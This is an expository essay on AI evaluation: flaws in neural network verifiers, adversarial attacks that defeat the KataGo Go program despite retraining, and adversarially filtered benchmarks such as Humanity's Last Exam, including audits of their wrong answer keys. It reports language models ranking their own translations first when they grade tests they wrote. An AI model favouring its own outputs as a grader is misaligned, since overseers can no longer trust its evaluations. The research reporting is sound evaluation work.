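The best public evidence comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a region, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The best results on four groups of instances were:

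| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Simple image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Deeper image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, each instance had a time limit of about two minutes, and three tools settled them all. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the image generators, for example, are much larger than the classifiers but have only five inputs that can vary.

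The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times larger. Vision transformers use the same kind of attention as language models. Some of the competition's image generators have this design, but the two image classifiers in its vision-transformer group have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

The regions are also small. A typical one contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the full range in each colour value, so a proof for that region doesn't cover other photographs. Ladner and colleagues report results on 10,000 test images for one network trained to be easy to verify. For 60% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved the network correct throughout the surrounding region. It ran out of time on 14%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On the remaining 25%,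 the network was wrong on either the original image or one close to it.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. When a verifier reports a false counterexample, the error is usually easy to detect by running the network on that input. A false proof is more dangerous because it looks the same as a valid one, and there may be no known failure to contradict it.

In the 2023 competition, no participant found a counterexample for any instance in a set that used vision transformers, and a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for all of them. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used another program.

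Zhou and colleagues therefore made networks with counterexamples that only the testers knew about. For each counterexample, they picked a random input, then a second point inside the region around it, and trained the network to misclassify the second point. They also trained the network to resist standard attacks everywhere else, because most verifiers run a quick attack first and would otherwise find the planted error without attempting a proof. These aims conflicted because attacks easily found the point if the network was very confident in its wrong answer, so the training made the wrong answer win by only a small margin.

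The resulting test has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. It also includes instances with no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume every region was unsafe. Any verifier that reports a proof for a region with a planted counterexample must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three leading verifiers.

But a verifier that never proves anything would pass this test. Testers also need regions that are known to be safe but are hard for a verifier to prove safe. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to make them. One is to calculate the exact distance from an input to the network's nearest error and set the region's radius just below that distance. Another is to use pairs of neurons in which at least one is always positive. A verifier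 that treats the neurons separately must allow for both being zero, and has to split the region many times to rule this out. The designer knows the rule behind the pairs and can prove the region safe in a few lines.

Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers 225 such instances, with ten minutes for each. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of them. The 14 instances made from paired neurons separated the tools most clearly:

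| Verifier | Paired-neuron instances proved |
|---|---|
| PyRAT | 14 |
| α,β-CROWN | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 |
| Marabou | 2 |
| nnenum | 0 |

Several verifiers reported counterexamples in regions that had none. Many of these mistakes came from rounding, for instance when a region's radius was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest error. In a separate test with regions slightly too large to be safe, a popular verifier wrongly reported proofs that such regions were safe. The cause was a bug in how it handled requirements containing "or", which its developers have since fixed.

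Rounding also makes it harder to say what counts as a counterexample. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds when running the network. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region, so one tool could prove a region safe, another could report a counterexample, and the judges could count both as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output met the conditions for a failure only to within 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had reported a proof.

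In a competition between neural network verifiers, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. One verifier, Agate, made 955 errors, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported, and it finished last. The organisers could detect the bad counterexamples by running the networks on them. They have no equally simple check for proofs, and in the long term they aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

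### Repeated attacks on a Go program

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues kept one version of KataGo fixed and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though amateur players can beat the attacker.

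In its most effective strategy, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. Scoring the game under the rules of Go is enough to check who won, but it doesn't identify which move was the mistake.

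KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring strategy | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

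Some of the defended programs resisted the earlier attacks. Most of the new attackers that won reliably used other versions of the ring strategy, so the programs had learned to handle the examples they trained on but not to protect rings in general. Introsort avoids this problem because it has a guarantee for every list, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for a Go network. Like any patched solver, each retrained network was a new system with its own errors.

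The win rates measure how well an attacker does after training against one particular opponent. KataGo could still beat every human who plays normally. But the defences failed even though Go is a favourable case for a defender, because it has fixed rules, a clear result and unlimited practice games.

### Language models that look for counterexamples

Language models can propose counterexamples in areas with no obvious way to search systematically, such as general mathematics. They make mistakes, so the counterexamples must be checked. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One model suggests an object that might violate a mathematical statement, a second writes a Lean proof that it does, and Lean accepts or rejects the proof.

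There were too few known examples for training, so they made more by removing conditions from proved theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without the condition "greater than 2", the statement is false, and the counterexample is 2. Any counterexample to the shortened statement must violate the removed condition, because otherwise it would contradict the original theorem. The models could therefore get partial credit for proving that some object violates that condition, even if they failed to prove the rest.

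This method produced about 575,000 practice problems from 322,000 theorems. Some of the problems have no solution, because a theorem may still be true without the condition.

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,058 problems based on textbooks of counterexamples. The models solved 222 with one attempt per problem and 302 with nine. The best of the other systems, a model built for writing proofs, solved 127 with one attempt and 224 with nine. Four general-purpose models from 2025 solved between 19 and 61 on the first attempt. These scores underestimate how often a model found the right object, because it also had to write a complete proof. They are also a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the trained models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the general-purpose models are well over a year old.

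The same models can look for errors in other programs' work. Li and colleagues collected 3,000 faulty translations of mathematical problems into Lean and 3,000 statements that an automated prover had produced as steps in its proofs. With nine attempts each, the models disproved 313 of the translations and 295 of the steps. A disproof shows for certain that a statement is false as written. If the models fail to find one, the statement may still be false, and they found none for most of the faulty translations.

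A language model can also write the program that does the searching. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, over two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,161 counterexamples and 1,947 proofs in the main track, 56 fewer results in total than the winner. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it and one from the winner. They could confirm Vibecheck's counterexamples by running the networks, but its proofs have had no such check. A bug that produced a false proof would not show in the score unless another tool found a counterexample.

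## Benchmarks made of questions that models got wrong

A *benchmark* is a set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to compare models. It stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so designers have started building benchmarks from questions that existing models fail. If the answer key is correct, each of these questions is a counterexample to the model that failed it. But a model's score on them doesn't measure its average-case reliability on ordinary questions, because the designers chose questions that were hard for particular models.

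Benchmark designers collect questions that models get wrong in two ways. In *adversarial filtering*, they start with an existing pool and discard the questions that a chosen model, the *adversary model*, gets right. In the other method, they ask people to write new questions, show the writers immediately whether the adversary model answers correctly, and keep the questions it gets wrong.

### Filtering a pool with AFLite

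The simplest filter runs the adversary model once and deletes every question it gets right. A lucky guess then removes a hard question, and an unlucky one keeps an easy question. AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, reduces the effect of luck by combining the predictions of many small classifiers. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter test questions, using a separate set of training questions:

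1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the training set, then use it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the answers from these lists, using a random selection of the training questions. Have it predict the answers to the other training questions and to all the test questions.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with new random selections.
4. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were correct.
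5. Remove every test question whose score reaches a threshold. Also remove the highest-scoring training questions that reach it, up to a fixed number per round.
6. Go back to step 2 with the questions that are left. Stop when few enough training questions remain, or when a round removes fewer of them than the fixed number.

For example, with 20 classifiers and a threshold of 75%, the filter removes a test question that 17 of them answer correctly and keeps one that only 12 answer correctly. The classifiers receive each question only as the adversary model's list of numbers, so "easy" means easy for that model. In most of Phang and colleagues' experiments, the first round alone removed more than half of the test questions.

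### From HellaSwag to expert exams

HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense, consists of multiple-choice questions with wrong answers generated by a language model. The designers selected the wrong answers that were hard for an adversary model to reject.

Adversarial NLI, from 2020, is a benchmark for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Human writers tried to produce examples that a model would label wrongly. They worked in three rounds, and between rounds the designers retrained the model with the examples collected so far, so the writers had to find errors that remained after retraining.

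Later designers screened questions with several language models. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, list the rules that some of them used:

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 12,000 | Remove questions that more than 4 of 8 models solved |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | 4,300 | Collect questions adversarially against GPT-4's answers |
| MMMU-Pro | 2025 | 3,500 | Remove questions that at least 3 of 4 text-only models solved |
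| KMMLU-Pro | 2025 | 2,800 | Remove questions that at least 4 of 7 small models solved |

The MMMU-Pro rule also removes a flaw, because questions that text-only models can solve don't test whether models understand images, which is the benchmark's purpose.

### The making of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how they made it. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects. Each question needed a short answer that was easy to check but hard to find online. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each.

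Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. They also had to test questions without an image on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be a lucky guess. The *Nature* paper words the multiple-choice rule differently, requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options.

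One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field graded each question that passed and suggested improvements. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final set from the questions rated good or outstanding. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which led to about 13,000 submissions and 6,000 candidates. The exam had 3,000 questions at launch.

In April 2025 the organisers cut the exam to 2,500 questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, they removed questions in which the public had reported errors and questions that were too easy to look up. To find the ones that were too easy to look up, they picked out questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, then checked these by hand. Scale AI reports that models scored about the same on the shorter version. The organisers also keep a private set of questions, which they can use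 to check whether a model has been fitted to the public ones.

### Why the first scores had to be low

The *Nature* paper reports these scores on the 2,500 questions:

| Model | Helped to screen the questions? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
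| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

The selection rule explains the low scores of the four screening models. If each had repeated its screening answers, all four would have failed every exact-answer question, and at most one could have been right on any multiple-choice question. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so their average score could not have exceeded 24% ÷ 4 = 6%. Their actual average was 4.9%. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted a score near zero without running the exam, so the result adds nothing to what the screening had established about these models.

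Some of their correct answers came from chance. Suppose a pool has 100 questions that a model always gets right, 100 that it always gets wrong and 100 that it gets right half the time. The model scores about 50% on the whole pool, and screening removes the roughly 150 questions it gets right. On a second run, it will get about 25 of the remaining 150 right. Its score on those questions has risen from 0 to 17%, although the model has not changed. The *Nature* paper says that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

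However, the paper also presents the low scores as evidence of a marked gap between models and human experts. One of its charts compares results on the exam with much higher results on older tests. The four models in the chart are the ones used to screen the questions, so selection alone could produce the contrast. Later models provide better evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not used to screen questions, still scored only 7.8%, so the questions were hard for more than the models used to select them. Even so, the human experts in the comparison are nearly 1,000 specialists who each knew the answers to their own questions.

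Selection also affects the exam's results on confidence. The organisers asked each model how sure it was of its answers and found that most were far too confident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. If a filter keeps only the 20 questions it got wrong, the model will look badly overconfident. The measured overconfidence of the four screening models is therefore partly a result of the filter. The later models are more informative on this too. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 50%, compared with 83–89% for the screening models.

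### Scores in late 2026

When the exam came out, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety declined to predict how long it would stay difficult. In Scale AI's announcement, he recalled that the best model had scored less than 10% on his MATH benchmark in 2021 and that scores passed 90% three years later.

The latest results are for HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. On 27 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 got only 58% and Astra only 50%. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations.

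The original screening did not use these models, so it did not lower their scores. The rise from GPT-5's 25% to 68% reflects real improvement, but its size is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of questions. The original questions have also been public since early 2025, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

The organisers also maintain a version called HLE-Rolling. According to an update dated 17 September 2026 on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. A model's score can therefore fall between releases even if the model hasn't changed. Google DeepMind researchers have instead built a test of easy questions, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how consistently models succeed.

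### How filtering can favour one of two equal models

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 70, only A is right on 10, only B is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. If the designer keeps only the 20 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% by construction and B scores 50%.

A2 is a newer model from the same developer as A. It also gets 80 questions right, but makes mostly the same mistakes as A. It solves 67 of the 70 questions that both A and B solved, 9 of the 10 that only A solved, 2 of the 10 that only B solved, and 2 of the 10 that neither solved.

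| Questions in the test | Number | A | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those A got wrong | 20 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Those B got wrong | 20 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Those both A and B got wrong | 10 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

All three models are equally good on the pool, but each filter produces a different ranking. Filtering on A also lowers A2's score relative to B's, because A2 shares most of A's errors. Filtering on both A and B treats those two equally but favors any model that came later. A developer who released A2 after such a test could report an improvement from 0% to 20%, even though A2 is no better than A on the pool. This effect may explain part of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet's 7.8% on Humanity's Last Exam.

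### What filtering did to 18 models

Phang and colleagues measured these effects in 2021 with 18 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They used each model in turn as the adversary in AFLite and tested all 18 on each filtered set. They trained the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering, and averaged the results over repeated runs.

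Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all models. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the set was filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed well above chance. On three of the datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary became stronger, possibly because weak models rely on simple shortcuts and a weak adversary keeps the questions on which those shortcuts fail.

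The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly noise. Strong filtering left scores on those two datasets between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. If 500 questions remain, for example, chance typically shifts a score near 40% by about two percentage points. On the two common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

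When the adversary and the model under test started from the same pretrained model, nearly every model ranked several places lower than it did on the full set, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall. No model rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random changes should have moved some models up.

The filter also tended to keep questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test question, and the official answer needed at least three votes. Agreement on the surviving questions was lower when the adversary was stronger. The questions removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. If people split three to two, a model that gives the minority answer counts as wrong, and the question is more likely to stay in the test. Phang and colleagues could not determine whether the surviving questions were difficult,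 ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest testing whether models can predict how the human answers divide, instead of scoring them against a single label. Later audits of Humanity's Last Exam also found faulty answer keys.

Their smaller study of human-written questions found similar effects. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in both rounds, scored well below chance, but that score reflects how the writers chose the questions and doesn't measure its ability. Phang and colleagues draw only tentative conclusions from this study because few such datasets existed and the adversaries used to build them were not among the strongest models.

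### Evidence from newer models

These results are from 2021. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Phang and colleagues trained them separately for each task, whereas general-purpose models now answer questions without such training. A model will still do badly on questions selected because it got them wrong. But we can't infer from the 2021 results how much this selection would lower related models' scores today, since that depends on how many errors the models share.

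*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checked whether its filtering had *helped* the model families used to do the filtering. These families scored well above three models from other families, which the study attributes to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. That is plausible, but comparing families cannot separate the effect of filtering from a difference in ability. Phang and colleagues could separate them because they tested the same models before and after filtering.

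Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, reworded questions from MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects, while trying to keep their meaning. They looked for changes that would affect one model's score but have little effect on the others, and found some that substantially altered the rankings. They edited questions rather than filtering them, but their results confirm that models from the 2020s differ enough in their errors for a test to target one of them.

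A model can also gain from helping make a test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), language models created translation tests and graded the results. Every model ranked its own translations first. This bias was greater when a model both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it. Using a model to screen questions tends to lower its score, while having it write and grade the test can raise it, so a designer needs to know what the model did in making the benchmark.

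### Ways to reduce the distortion

One remedy is to screen questions with models that will not appear in the ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers did this for part of a set of factual accuracy tests. They collected questions that reflect what many users want to know, had Gemini 2.5 Pro find answers with a search tool, and kept only the answers that Wikipedia supported. Five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, then tried to answer the questions from memory. The researchers kept the questions that all five got wrong, and three people checked each remaining question and answer. The ranked models were all proprietary, so none of them had screened these questions.

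This avoids a direct penalty for any ranked model, but a question could enter the pool only if Gemini 2.5 Pro found an answer to it, which may favour Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro (76%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (63%) took the top two places on this test, ahead of Grok 4 (59%). A separate FACTS test, on using web search, may have the opposite bias, because the designers filtered some of its questions against Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in the overall ranking but 13th of 15 on the search test. However, it may be worse at searching, and Gemini 3 Pro came first on the same test, so the filter cannot have handicapped the whole family very much.

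Designers can also screen with several models, so that the test depends less on the errors of any one. Lee and colleagues did this for KMMMU, a set of Korean exam questions with images. Four models tried the questions in turn, and each one's correct answers were removed before the next model started:

| Screening model | Questions tried | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 68,214 | 18,309 | 49,905 |
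| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 41,515 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 23,147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 3,466 |

Only 5% of the pool remained after filtering. The four models had unequal influence on the result, because Gemini 2.5 Flash removed 85% of the questions that reached it. A single strong model has less influence under a rule such as MMLU-Pro's, which removes a question only if more than half of the models solve it.

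Lee and colleagues compared the wording of the surviving questions with that of the original pool and found a similar spread. This is evidence that the filter did not remove whole topics, but it does not show whether the ranking of models changed. They acknowledge that the final set is not a random sample of Korean exam questions. Three further models all got the same 627 questions wrong, and the paper describes this harder subset as dependent on those models. One of the three was GPT-5-nano, so the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on the subset may be too low compared with those of unrelated models.

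A milder filter removes only the questions that every screening model solves. Artificial Analysis uses a version of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, that leaves out 30 of its 70 questions because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. Removing those questions cannot change the seven models' order on those runs, but it widens the gaps between their scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would solve all 30 omitted questions, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full test.

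The most informative remedy is to also report scores on the unfiltered pool, as Phang and colleagues did. Readers can then see how much of a low score comes from selection and whether the ranking depends on the filter. The main results for KMMMU and FACTS cover only the selected questions. Running every model on all 68,214 KMMMU candidates would be expensive, but a random sample of 1,000 would give each score a margin of error of about three percentage points.

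This would be harder for Humanity's Last Exam, because experts never reviewed the attempts that failed the screening, and some of their answers may be wrong. The organisers would first have to review a random sample of them to the same standard as the questions that passed. Even then, the scores would apply only to questions that people wrote hoping to defeat a model.

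## Failures caused by the test itself

A model can fail a question because the answer key is wrong, because the question has no answer, or because the testing software cuts off or misreads what the model wrote. None of these failures is a genuine counterexample. These faults are especially common in tests built from questions that models got wrong, because selecting those questions also selects the ones with wrong answer keys.

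### Why selecting failures selects bad questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model fails those 50 however good it is. If it gets 80% of the other 950 right, it also makes 190 real errors, so the faulty key causes 50 of its 240 failures, or 21%. A better model that gets 98% of the other 950 right makes only 19 real errors, so the faulty key causes 50 of its 69 failures, or 72%.

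This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. If b is the share of bad questions and e is the model's error rate on sound ones, the share of its failures that come from bad questions is

b / (b + (1 − b)e)

| Accuracy on sound questions | Real errors | Failures on bad questions | Bad share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
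| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 50 | 98% |

The calculation assumes that the model never matches a wrong key. It sometimes will, because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, picks the wrong option by luck, or saw the key during training. If it matches one wrong key in five, the 21% falls to 17% and the 72% to 68%. The calculation also treats every question as either sound or bad, but many faulty questions are only ambiguous, and a model may pass those on some runs.

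Screening with several models can make the problem much worse. Suppose that four models each get 80% of the sound questions right, and that the designer keeps only the questions all four fail. If the models always miss the same questions, 21% of the questions kept are still bad. If their errors are independent, all four miss only about 1.5 of the 950 sound questions, and 97% of the questions kept are bad. With real models, the percentage is somewhere between these two figures.

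About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts at writing questions for Humanity's Last Exam passed its screening. If each attempt had been a separate question and 5% had wrong answer keys, 3,500 bad questions would have passed automatically, making up 27% of the 13,000. The 5% is invented, and some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, but the example shows how much work was left for the human reviewers, whom the organisers did not expect to fully verify each solution.

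### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradict the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse checked 321 questions using one of its agents and independent experts, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The literature supported about half of the answers, and about 20% depended on interpretation.

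One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, and scientists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It blamed such questions on the exam's incentives, because contributors had to write questions that the models got wrong and reviewers could skip any check that would take more than five minutes.

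A published paper that contradicts an answer is good evidence against it, but papers can be wrong too. The Decoder's headline, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, goes further than the audit, although the full headline adds "or misleading".

The exam's organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before release, they had asked students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full. They used the results to find and fix common faults, then repeated the audit with another 200. Auditors, authors and organisers discussed each reported error until they agreed. The organisers estimate from this that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. After FutureHouse's report, they commissioned a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate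 of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule. The organisers have a good argument for using several reviewers, because in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They also point out, less reassuringly, that some answers come from contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. If nobody outside one laboratory can confirm an answer, a tester cannot show that a model's different answer is wrong.

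Even by the organisers' figure, about 385 of the 2,500 questions are disputed. A model that got every undisputed question right and gave answers that differed from the key on the rest would score about 85%, and all its failures would be open to dispute.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. Experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models attempted the questions as a cross-check. The auditors passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The share of questions that were originally sound may be higher than the 27% passed unchanged, because the auditors passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was correct, and they classed many as uncertain because they lacked the expertise or sources to decide.

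Many of the revisions also changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The test results give a rough estimate of how many changed the question or the answer. The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score by 38 percentage points on the text-only questions where either of these changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%. A share of 26% would be around 560 questions, so perhaps half of the revisions changed only the explanation.

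| Model | Changed questions: before | After | All text-only questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 40% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 39% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 25% | 36% |

The models did at least as well on the corrected questions as on the exam as a whole, and some did much better. The original screening would produce this pattern because it excluded easy questions with correct keys but could admit easy questions with wrong keys, which became easy again once someone corrected the key. Another possible explanation is that the new keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give, since AI models proposed some of the repairs. Zhai and colleagues had experts make the final decision, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

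Some corrections are debatable. One question concerned a way to speed up a language model, in which a second model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each token. It asked how often the main model accepts a token if the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because drafting and checking use different calculations on the chip and round differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm, though the original answer may well be correct for a real machine. Other errors were clear-cut, such as a formula that gave wrong values for small cases that can be worked out directly.

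Bad questions explain only part of the low scores. By the same estimate, about a third of GPT-5.2's failures on the original exam were on questions that needed a correction, and it still got nearly half of those wrong after the correction.

### Using a model's failures to find wrong keys

If bad questions accumulate among a good model's failures, those failures are a sensible place to look for wrong answer keys. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) came across this by accident in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They were estimating a model's average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the official answer a lower probability. They used a small number of labelled examples, choosing those likely to be most informative. The method worked well in most cases but failed for one version of Llama 2 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or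 negative.

They looked at the sentences with the highest losses and found that many had the wrong label:

| Probability the model gave the official label | Sentences | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7% | 45 | 75% |
| Below 5% | 136 | 67% |

The roughly 90 wrong labels in the larger group made up less than 1% of the pool of 10,000 sentences. Removing the 45 sentences improved the estimate, and removing all 136 fixed it. A smaller model had chosen examples successfully from the same data, apparently because it was less likely to pick the mislabelled ones.

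The method is less precise on harder material. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key, and an automated checker with a search tool examined 998 of them. It classified the key as wrong on 238 (24%) and right on 653, and left the rest unresolved. The 24% applies only to questions selected as suspicious, not to the benchmarks as a whole, and it depends on the checker's accuracy.

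Bayes' rule helps explain why the two results differ so much. Classifying a film review is easy, so when a model confidently disagrees with the label, the error is more likely to be in the label. Models make many more real errors on difficult security questions, and most of the disagreements there come from those errors.

Low confidence may help reviewers find a different fault, faulty wording in the questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired such questions, the models' average stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 percentage points. That change is too small to identify a bad question by itself, but low confidence could help a reviewer decide which questions to read first.

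### Answers that the test loses

A model can also get almost no credit on questions it can answer correctly. SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, limits answers to five tokens. The service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request returned an error message. The grading program searched those messages for answer letters, found a few matches by accident, and gave the model 0.3%. After Berriche and colleagues raised the limit to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

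Another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stops a model as soon as it starts a new line. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the benchmark always stopped it too early. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before grading, raised its score by 85.9 points.

Faulty grading can also hide failures. On one task with 1,000 questions, the grading program could read only two of Gemma-4's answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total, so the model scored 100%. Counting every question would have given it 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of its knowledge of security, since it scored 70.9% when the researchers standardised the instructions and the grading.

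These are extreme cases, but smaller effects were common. Under the standardised procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that some of their choices have reasonable alternatives, so the new rankings are not the only correct ones.

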